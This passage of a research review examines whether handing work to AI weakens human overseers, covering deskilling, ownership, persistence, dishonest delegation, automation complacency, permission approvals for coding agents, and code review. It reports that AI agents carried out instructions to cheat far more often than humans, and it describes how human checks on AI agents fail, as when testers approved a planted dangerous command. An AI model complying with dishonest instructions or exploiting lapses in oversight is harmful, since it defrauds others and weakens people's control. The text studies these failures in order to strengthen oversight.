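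Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their practice, so the finalists are those who use it to practise more effectively. This fits the results, but the results are fragile. The difference between finalists and other users was barely significant (p = 0.048), and when Yao included less active users, the pattern predicted smaller gains among finalists too. The timing of the change in practice habits also does not closely match the release of AI tools, so some of the change may be unrelated to AI. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is much stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters.

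Yao's more useful point is that an exam without AI can show whether a learner has acquired a skill, even when practice records and finished work look the same either way. Such an exam would help a firm decide whether a new assessor is ready to oversee claims, but it would not by itself make him ready. Yao's data don't show whether people practise more when they know the exam is coming or whether the exam only selects those who would have practised anyway.

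Professionals may divide in a similar way. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved the drafts of practising patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been given AI did better than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor. The experimenters think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, perhaps depending on how much they already knew.

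### The junior work that trains overseers

Experts usually learn by doing simpler work for someone more experienced. Technology can interrupt this training even when nobody intends it to. Yao cites research on robotic surgery, which let the expert surgeon control the whole procedure from a console and left trainees with less to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found their own ways to practise.

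AI may be weakening this kind of training in open-source software. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines Google Summer of Code, a programme in which experienced contributors mentor newcomers, some of whom later become mentors. It draws on the mentors' mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators.

Mentors had relied on proposals and small starter tasks to judge what newcomers could do. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found the person could not run basic commands. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply. A mentee told a mentor to expect no more code until the mentee's AI usage limit renewed. Mentors said they now spent more time checking work and enforcing rules about AI, and less time teaching. One organisation left the programme because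 it could not keep up.

AI also helped by giving newcomers faster feedback, and some mentors used it to prepare teaching material. Xing and colleagues did not interview any mentees or test their skills, so their study is good evidence that mentors find newcomers harder to assess, but weaker evidence that newcomers are learning less. People with complaints may also be more likely to post on a mailing list.

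A more basic threat is that firms may stop hiring juniors. Fan cites two early studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), as evidence that junior hiring has declined at firms that adopted AI. Such a decline could have other causes, such as the turbulence in the technology labour market between 2022 and 2025 that Yao mentions. The number of new hires also doesn't measure how well firms train them. A firm that hires half as many juniors but gives each of them harder cases and more attention might end up with nearly as many experts.

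Economists have modelled how automating entry-level tasks could cut off the supply of experts, but this is still an extrapolation. The experiments lasted from an hour to a few months, and most studied students. Fan knows of no data that track how sustained AI use affects people's unaided ability across a population. Nobody has yet followed a group of people from learning a profession with AI to becoming senior enough to oversee the AI's work.

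If a shortage is coming, it will be hard to see at first. Like Bainbridge's former manual operators, most of today's senior overseers learned their work before a machine could do it. A firm could stop training juniors now and see little change in the quality of its oversight until its senior overseers retire.

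## Whether people care less about work they hand over

A firm could keep its assessors skilled and still get poor oversight from them if they stopped caring how the claims turned out. This possibility is what the extinction-of-experience idea adds to Bainbridge's account, but researchers rarely measure concern directly. Most of the relevant studies measure one of four other things, each of which could feed concern:

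- Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work or a goal is one's own. People tend to look after what they regard as theirs.
- Enjoyment of a task, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation, gives people a reason to return to the work and pay attention to it even when nobody makes them.
- Persistence means carrying on when a task gets hard. Concern achieves little without it, because reopening a doubtful claim takes effort.
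- Felt responsibility for others is the sense of having to answer for what happens to them. It comes closest to concern, because its object is the outcome and not the task.

A claims assessor can enjoy her work, feel ownership of it, or care about the people it affects without feeling the other two. She may be proud of a decision because it is hers and hardly think about the policyholder. Or she may find claims tedious but reopen a refusal because a family is living under a leaking roof. A study showing that people enjoy their work less or feel less ownership of it therefore does not establish that they care less about the people it affects.

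### How work comes to feel like one's own

In the standard psychological theory, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, putting effort into it and getting to know it closely. An assessor who decides a storm claim herself does all three, because she chooses what to check, spends an hour on the file and learns the details of the house. If she approves an AI's summary instead, she keeps the power to refuse but puts in little effort and learns little about the house.

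Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when an AI writes people's personal goals for them. They had 470 American adults write at least 100 words about their past year. Half, chosen at random, then wrote three goals for themselves. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing. The researchers scored the goals on whether they were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Two weeks later, 332 participants reported what they had done about their goals.

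| | Wrote their own goals | Received goals from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Ownership at the start (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Ownership two weeks later | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment at the start (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Commitment two weeks later | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Acted on at least two of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The goals the AI wrote were better formed, but people felt less ownership of them and did less to act on them. People also remembered them less accurately, although they contained more numbers and deadlines. The loss of commitment that came from feeling less ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities than among confident people. Chi and colleagues point out that unconfident people are probably the most likely to ask an AI for help.

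The effect on behaviour is large, but ownership may not be what caused it. In the researchers' analysis, ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on whether people acted, and the confidence interval for this path almost reached zero. Chi and colleagues measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so acting on a goal can't have been what made people feel they owned it. But the AI chose the goals as well as wording them, and it knew only what each person had put in a short reflection. Someone who dislikes running and was given a goal to run three times a week would feel little ownership of it and would also not run. People who wrote their own goals could choose things they were already inclined to do. A comparison in which people picked the goals and the AI only worded them would separate these explanations.

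The experiment also reverses the usual arrangement at work, where a person or firm sets the goal and the AI carries it out. It is good evidence that people put less into goals that something else has set for them, but weaker evidence about an assessor who still wants policyholders to get what they are owed and has only handed over the work of achieving that.

The loss of commitment did not grow over the two weeks. Commitment barely changed among people with AI-written goals and fell slightly among the others, so the gap narrowed. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, in which commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to fall much further. That seems doubtful, since an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale leaves plenty of room to fall. The study found a one-off drop, whereas the extinction of experience is supposed to be progressive.

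People's accounts of their own AI use are more mixed. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), respondents each described one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Work tended not to feel like theirs when they had only approved what the AI produced. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work, rewritten the output or argued with it. Some felt more ownership after the AI had failed badly, because they worked out what they wanted by rejecting its version.

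How well people knew the work also mattered. One respondent did not feel responsible for an AI-written codebase because they did not understand much of it, and they expected to be annoyed at having to fix it later. This is close to the lack of concern that the thesis predicts.

But people could also feel strong ownership of work they were unable to do. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they felt was theirs if they hadn't had AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents who could not draw had long wanted to make illustrated books, and they were proud of the pictures they made with AI. An overseer who feels that a project is hers but cannot judge its quality might defend its mistakes.

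Only 52 people completed this survey, most of them heavy AI users whom the researchers had reached through their own networks. Respondents also said the tasks they disowned were often ones they would rather not do at all, such as routine emails. They may never have cared about these tasks, in which case delegating them didn't make them care less.

If control and effort produce ownership, better AI should reduce ownership because it leaves people less to do. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting in which the AI's competence and initiative varied. Participants generally rated ownership and the meaningfulness of the job higher when the AI was less competent or waited for instructions. The study was small and measured reactions to a staged meeting, but it suggests that findings from older and weaker systems could understate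 the loss of ownership.

### Enjoyment after the AI has gone

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people go back to working without AI. In four experiments, more than 3,500 participants did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post or drafting an email. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, while others had no help with either, according to Braun (2025) in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. In their summary for managers, in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, the researchers report that intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people moved from AI-assisted work to an unaided task. Both stayed about the same among people who worked unaided throughout.

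Participants felt less in control while they worked with the AI. On the unaided task, they regained that feeling but became bored. A sense of control is one source of ownership, and it recovered as enjoyment declined, which is a good reason not to treat the two together as motivation.

Wu and colleagues think people were bored because AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting. Or writing an email by hand may feel slow after watching a machine write one in seconds. Either way, people were bored by a different task from the one they had shared with the AI. The study doesn't show that a manager who used ChatGPT for a performance review cared less about the employee. The reviews written with AI were longer and more helpful in tone.

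The result matters most for overseers who alternate between reviewing AI output and doing the work themselves. An assessor who approves AI summaries all morning and then reads twenty files herself may find the files duller than she used to. The experiments were too short to show whether she would get used to this.

Other research finds that AI makes people more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes several such studies. In one, Iranian students of English who had ChatGPT-assisted instruction became more motivated and wrote more accurately than a control group. In another, Chinese university students became more motivated after using Duolingo and similar tools for eight weeks, apparently because they felt more in control, less anxious and more capable. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports that employees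 who worked with AI were more engaged, partly because they found their work more meaningful and felt more creative.

These findings need not contradict those of Wu and colleagues. The language students still had to practise the language themselves, and the AI made practice less frightening. AI seems more likely to preserve enjoyment when a person uses it to do the task than when the person watches it do the task, which is the position of an overseer who only approves. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* supports a similar distinction. It concludes that people who take a passive part early in creative work can end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and that the better writers may suffer most.

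### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In each, some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the correct solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone, any of which they could skip. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a decision to stop trying.

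| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Trial 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Trial 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The striking figures from the first trial are the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions, and those people would have solved fewer problems and skipped more even if they had never used the AI.

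In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI and excluded similar shares of both groups. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points but remained significant, while the difference in skipping shrank to three points and was not significant (p = 0.24). In the third trial, which had a smaller sample, the difference in skipping was significant. Together, the trials provide fairly good evidence that people do worse just after losing the AI, and weaker evidence that they give up more.

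In the second trial, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who said they had mainly asked for hints. The two groups had performed about equally before the AI was available. But participants chose how to use it, and someone who wants to finish a dull survey quickly has a reason both to ask for answers and to skip problems.

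People might also skip problems because they lack practice. A participant who let GPT-5 solve eleven problems had practiced fractions far less that day than one who worked alone, and would find the last three problems harder. That participant could give up on them without having lost any motivation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. If a machine answers in two seconds, five minutes of arithmetic feels like an imposition, and handing over the next problem becomes more tempting. This would resemble a shifting baseline, but within one person and over fifteen minutes. It would fit with the reluctance of METR's developers to take on twenty hours of work that AI could finish in two. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people don't find out what they are capable of if they never struggle with a problem.

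Effort can also fall simply because further work would add little. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues ran an experiment with professional illustrators and found that AI made the early improvements to a picture come faster but sharply reduced what further work added. An illustrator who stops early may care about the picture as much as before but see that another three hours would barely improve it. The same could be true of an assessor whose AI is right 99 times in 100. She would find few errors per hour of checking, so if she checked less, that would be poor evidence that she had stopped caring as much.

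### Honesty and blame

Studies of responsibility come closer to measuring concern for other people, but their results seem to conflict. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. They could cheat by reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

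People were less honest when a machine did the reporting, and how much less depended on how they instructed it. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". About 50% did when they chose which example data to train the machine on. Only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were nearly the same whether people had to delegate or chose to.

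The dial makes the fall in honesty look somewhat larger than it was. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have picked that setting about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported as well as the share of honest people.

Their explanation is that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and a vague instruction lets them cheat without seeing themselves that way. An insurance manager who would never write the rule "refuse valid claims under 300 dollars" might still ask an AI to bring down the cost of small claims and not look into how it did so. Delegation would then have weakened the manager's sense of responsibility for the policyholders without reducing the manager's skill.

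This weakening also occurs when people delegate to other people. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, at similar rates for human and machine agents. In a second task, participants reported earnings on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, whereas the AI models, all of which are now old, carried out about 60% to 95%.

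Köbis and colleagues measured temptation more than indifference, because their participants stood to gain from cheating. A salaried assessor usually gains nothing by approving a wrong refusal. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, so most had not lost the wish to do it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people take more responsibility when they work with an AI. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The other member was either a colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated who was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

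Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. They did so whether they imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else, and whether the mistake was serious or just a filing error. Part of the difference was explained by their seeing the AI as less free to choose its actions. An assessor who thinks this way would not excuse herself by saying that the system made the decision. The result is evidence against the simplest account of delegation, in which people feel no responsibility because they assign it all to the machine.

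Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated responsibility, not behaviour, so their results don't show whether people who accept more responsibility also check more carefully. Their scale also recorded how people divided responsibility, not how much they felt, so a person could accept 59% of the responsibility for a mistake that hardly troubles them. In the first study, people who imagined working with an AI took an average of 48 points themselves and put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the machine.

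The timing also differs, because readers of the stories were told that something had gone wrong and then asked who was responsible, whereas an overseer has to make the effort beforehand, when nothing seems wrong. Expecting blame might make her check more carefully, but it might also make her reluctant to override the AI if she thinks a mistake that follows its recommendation will be easier to defend than one of her own. Wei and colleagues' respondent was describing real code and felt no responsibility for it.

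The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can believe that the human is to blame when things go wrong and still find it easier to be careless or dishonest when acting through a machine. An experiment could connect the findings by giving overseers identical case files and telling some that a colleague had decided the cases and others that an AI had. It would then count how many files each group reopened.

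### Citizens and the wars they do not fight

Political scientists have tested a related idea about war. If personal exposure makes people scrutinise what is done in their name, citizens should be more critical of a war when they or their families might have to fight in it. Conscription increases citizens' exposure, and drones reduce the exposure of their country's soldiers.

In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) used a survey experiment to test how a country's recruitment policy affects whether Americans think a war is worth fighting. They concluded that conscription lowers mass support for war, and The National Interest's *Public Cares More about Policies that Impose Costs or Confer Benefits* (2011) quotes this conclusion.

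Later experiments complicated the result. In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, participants considered whether the United States should defend South Korea. The prospect of bringing back the draft significantly reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans. A draft puts families in both parties at risk, so that risk alone cannot explain the difference. The effect among Democrats was also smaller when the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally, which suggests that some of them were thinking about fairness as well as their own risk.

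Research on drones supports the same conclusion, with similar qualifications. Earlier studies found that weapons that remove the risk of military casualties increase public support for using force. McDonald and Walsh (2021) argue that these studies may overstate the effect, because leaders may choose drones for the conflicts in which ground troops would be in most danger. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, call the effects of drones "important but nuanced".

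Attitudes reported in surveys may not change what happens. Margulies notes in *Drafting restraint* that several studies find lower public support for war under conscription, but there is little evidence that conscription makes states start fewer conflicts. Part of the reason may be that the tests treat every form of conscription as imposing the same burdens. Still, the findings are a reason to be cautious about inferring how an overseer will act from her answers to a questionnaire.

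The comparison with delegation is also loose. Lower support for a war is not the same as closer scrutiny of it, since a frightened parent may oppose a war without learning anything about it. Conscription also exposes people to personal harm, whereas an assessor deciding claims is exposed to the work and never stood to lose her own roof. These experiments support the idea that people become more critical when they have something at stake, not that they care about what they have regular contact with. An overseer could have a stake in the work without regular contact with it, or the reverse.

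### Care as something people practise

Rousse's view of care as a set of skills would explain how concern could decline even if a person's stake had not changed. Rousse counts four skills. Two are receptivity (the capacity to be struck by something as important) and commitment without guarantees. Another is putting a vague concern into words that other people can act on, as when the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise and organise against something they had already suffered. The last is coordinating with people through requests, promises and repairs when something breaks down.

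On this view, caring about something is never finished, because there is always more that could go well or badly. The skills therefore need constant use. Rousse judges an AI system by whether it supports these activities or does them in a person's place.

The assessor illustrates how this might happen. When she read files herself, she sometimes felt that something was off about a refusal before she could say why. She then worked out what it was, argued her case to her manager and risked being wrong. If the AI gives her a finished decision with reasons, she can go months without doing any of this. She may sincerely say that she cares about policyholders but no longer be struck by anything in their claims.

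The argument holds only if care, like other skills, fades without practice, and the findings on typing and flying cannot show that it does. Some experiences suggest the opposite, since people who have been away from a friend or a home town for years often find they care as much as ever, or more.

It is also unclear how general these skills are. If receptivity is one general capacity, the assessor can practise it with her children, her garden and the local council, and automating claims will do it little harm. The only danger would then be AI that handles the ambiguity in most of a person's life. If receptivity is instead specific to each domain, delegating claims could weaken her concern for them. But that loss looks much like a loss of familiarity, so her weaker concern may not need a separate explanation.

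Chi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to evidence for the argument. People who turned their reflections into goals in their own words were more committed to those goals than people who had an AI do it, as Rousse would predict. But a single session can't show a skill fading. Showing that would require finding that people who had used AI to set their goals for months were then less able to commit themselves to something new.

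### Concern for a domain

Researchers have almost always asked people about a specific task, such as the goals they had just set, the email they had just written or the fractions they were working on. Concern for a domain is broader. An assessor who has it cares how storm claims turn out for policyholders in general, including claims her colleagues decide and problems nobody has assigned to her. She can lose interest in reading invoices and still have that concern, just as a teacher can hate marking and care about the pupils.

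Work alienation is somewhat closer to caring less about the work. *The dark side of Gen-AI-assisted clinical work collaboration* describes it as a deep estrangement from one's work process, role and outputs, and argues that it becomes more likely when AI drafts and summarises for doctors and nurses. Alienation covers a whole job and lasts longer than boredom. But a nurse who feels estranged from the notes an AI writes may still worry about the patient.

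Nobody seems to have measured how much people care about a domain before and after they hand its work to an AI. The Tokyo study did measure concern, by asking children whether they wanted to protect the animals they were shown. An insurer could similarly give its assessors a free hour and see whether they spend it fixing a fault in how the firm treats policyholders, when they would get no credit for fixing it and no blame for leaving it. If the insurer introduced AI at some offices a year before others, it could compare the two groups and check whether any decline in concern was larger than the decline that follows an ordinary change of duties.

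## What distance from the work does to checking it

Link 3 of the argument concerns whether an assessor who has lost touch with storm claims would still check the AI's decisions well. There is now a good deal of evidence on how people check AI, but most of it concerns people who were overloaded, bored or inexperienced, not people who had lost touch with work they used to do.

### From noticing to taking over

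Suppose the AI refuses a claim for a damaged roof because it has misread the date on the roofer's invoice. The assessor has to complete four steps to correct the mistake.

| Step | What the assessor does | What it mostly draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that the refusal looks odd for a claim of this kind | Familiarity |
| Diagnosing | Finds the misread date | Competence |
| Deciding to act | Reopens the file, although it will take forty minutes | Concern |
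| Taking over | Decides the claim herself | Competence |

If she fails at any step, the refusal stands. Some of the airline pilots in the simulator study, for example, noticed the faulty altimeter but did not check it against the others. The table is a simplification, because concern matters from the start. Someone who doesn't care about the claim won't read the summary closely enough to find it odd.

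People can have doubts about an AI's advice and follow it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The study suggests that people may accept a wrong recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Someone who accepts it to save effort has failed at deciding to act, while someone who can't verify it has failed at diagnosis. The results don't show how often each happened.

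Overseers may also stop acting because they can't see their actions doing any good. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Each week the tutors read at least five of the assistant's conversations and gave feedback on its answers. They disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered. For most of the term the feedback changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality first, and it went into the assistant only once.

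These tutors still taught weekly classes and graded exercises, so they had plenty of contact with students and statistics. Their complaints therefore came from the oversight job itself. Similarly, giving an insurer's assessors more claims to decide by hand would not necessarily make the checking less tedious.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Several things make people miss errors in a system that usually works, and none of them requires any loss of skill.

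Automation complacency depends partly on where people direct their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. When participants also had other tasks, those whose system's reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently with either system. People with other things to do apparently stop watching a system that seems dependable. An assessor who approves claims between phone calls is in this position, as is nearly everyone who uses an AI agent while working on something else.

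Attention also declines over time during a monotonous watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Something similar seems to happen when people approve an AI agent's actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the command in one of these requests for a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

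Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. The testers may also have had less reason to care than most developers, since the projects were not their own. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, a developer with a real project at stake would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to catch most such commands.

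Even people who are fresh and have no other task miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. When they seldom find what they are searching for, they tend to give up sooner and to need stronger evidence before deciding they have found it. The testers' dangerous command was rare in this sense, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw many dangerous commands, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to rarity.

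A better AI also gives people less reason to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua modelled this effect and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés with an AI's help to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with a weaker one. They also failed to improve over time, while those with the weaker AI did improve.

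Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks in the subtitle whether it is "better when the human is asleep at the wheel". It might be, if the AI makes better decisions alone than with a person who sometimes wrongly overrules it. An employer would then lose little by having an inattentive recruiter. But an overseer often has to catch the rare mistake that does serious harm, and average accuracy across 44 résumés is a poor measure of that ability.

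All these lapses occurred within a single experiment, which is too short for anyone's skills to fade. So an assessor who misses an error after three years of approving summaries may have lost her familiarity with claims, or she may just be paying as much attention as most people pay to a reliable machine. The two explanations call for different remedies ("Ways to keep overseers practised and engaged").

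### How people supervise AI agents now

Developers who use AI agents tend to approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, though, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to interrupting it in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does between one human message and the next.)

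Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from checking each step before it happens to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the view that people stop supervising. But some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if nobody paid closer attention, because someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

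The data can't show what experienced users fail to notice. When agents worked through Anthropic's programming interface, people were less involved in the most complex tasks than in the simplest. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Claude Code's users examine its plans much more closely than its individual actions. They approve 97% of its requests to take particular actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's announcement. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not bad in itself. The contrast with plans is more informative, because judging a plan mostly requires people to know what they want. They may keep rejecting plans they dislike long after they can no longer tell whether the agent carried one out properly.

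In code review, a programmer traditionally reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 changes that 802 developers proposed between January 2024 and April 2026.

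By the end, output per developer had roughly doubled. The number of proposed changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer also doubled. As automated review spread, the share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

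Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. Developers were also not especially likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix within two weeks. Perhaps the lost reviews would have caught few defects, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how easy the code will be to maintain.

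Another difficulty with counting reversals is that developers reverse a change only after somebody notices what is wrong with it. If people across the company understood the code less well, they would notice fewer faults both before and after release. The count could then stay flat while undetected faults accumulated. An insurer would have the same problem if it judged its assessors by how many decisions they later corrected.

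*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader study, covered 54,000 to 162,000 code changes per quarter. Changes with traces of AI were less likely than others to have a human reviewer, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024, before agents were common. Comments per line also fell for changes without traces of AI, perhaps because some contained AI-written code that left no trace, or because reviewers had become less thorough with everything.

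People don't necessarily review AI's work less carefully than a person's. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9% more comments. The gap in the broader study could therefore reflect differences in who uses AI and for what. At that company, the volume of work seems to have weakened review more than any leniency towards AI did.

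Reviewers describe a heavier load and a different job. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Interviewees said the heavier load led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. Hallsworth also cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI a lot reported 12% more mental fatigue.

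Newman and colleagues asked developers how reviewing had changed. Of the 322 who answered, half agreed that it had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. This also bears on link 2, because it suggests that reviewers now learn less from supervisory contact. In addition, 31% said that authors now took criticism of their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. One explanation from the interviews is that authors feel less ownership of code that an AI wrote. Authors, who are best placed to check the code before anyone else sees it, may then have less reason to do so.

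Some evidence also suggests that people doubt their own ability to check AI. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff on a German campus three times in about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants remained confident that their answers to difficult problems were correct, but became less confident that they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 47.8% were right, but the share who believed they were right was 34.6 percentage points higher.

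This is weak evidence of declining ability. The three surveys used no control group or statistical test and had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left between surveys. Falling confidence might even be an improvement in people who had been overconfident. The gap between belief and accuracy is more worrying, because someone who is wrongly confident in an answer has little reason to check it.

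### Whether experts catch more errors

People who know the work well generally catch more of an AI's mistakes than people who don't, which is consistent with the idea that distance from the work makes people worse at checking it. But even people who know the work well still miss many mistakes.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

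| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right when the system was wrong, but the three groups were nearly indistinguishable when it was correct. A hospital that looked only at ordinary results would not have known which of its radiologists could catch the system's mistakes, and might not notice if that ability declined.

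Other medical studies find a similar pattern. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that when an AI gave wrong advice on X-rays, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled medical students most. The effect shrank with clinical experience and did not appear among doctors with at least 11 years of it. The more experienced doctors were also less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI's was right, so they were not simply ignoring the AI.

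Experts do sometimes ignore an AI's advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored. The novices followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong, but were more accurate overall because the experienced tutors sometimes rejected good advice. If an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a novice who accepts everything gets 95 right. An expert who catches three of the five errors but wrongly overrules four correct answers gets 94. The expert is less accurate but may be the better overseer if any of those three errors would have done serious harm.

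Experts also miss errors when they check an AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught large errors more often than small ones, but still disputed only 55% of the ratings that were off by four points. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent about automation, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent this.

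These experiments probably overstate how well people would do at work. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, and a radiologist whose AI was right 99 times in 100 would have much less reason to be suspicious. But participants in an experiment know no patient will suffer if they accept bad advice, so they may try less hard than they would in a clinic.

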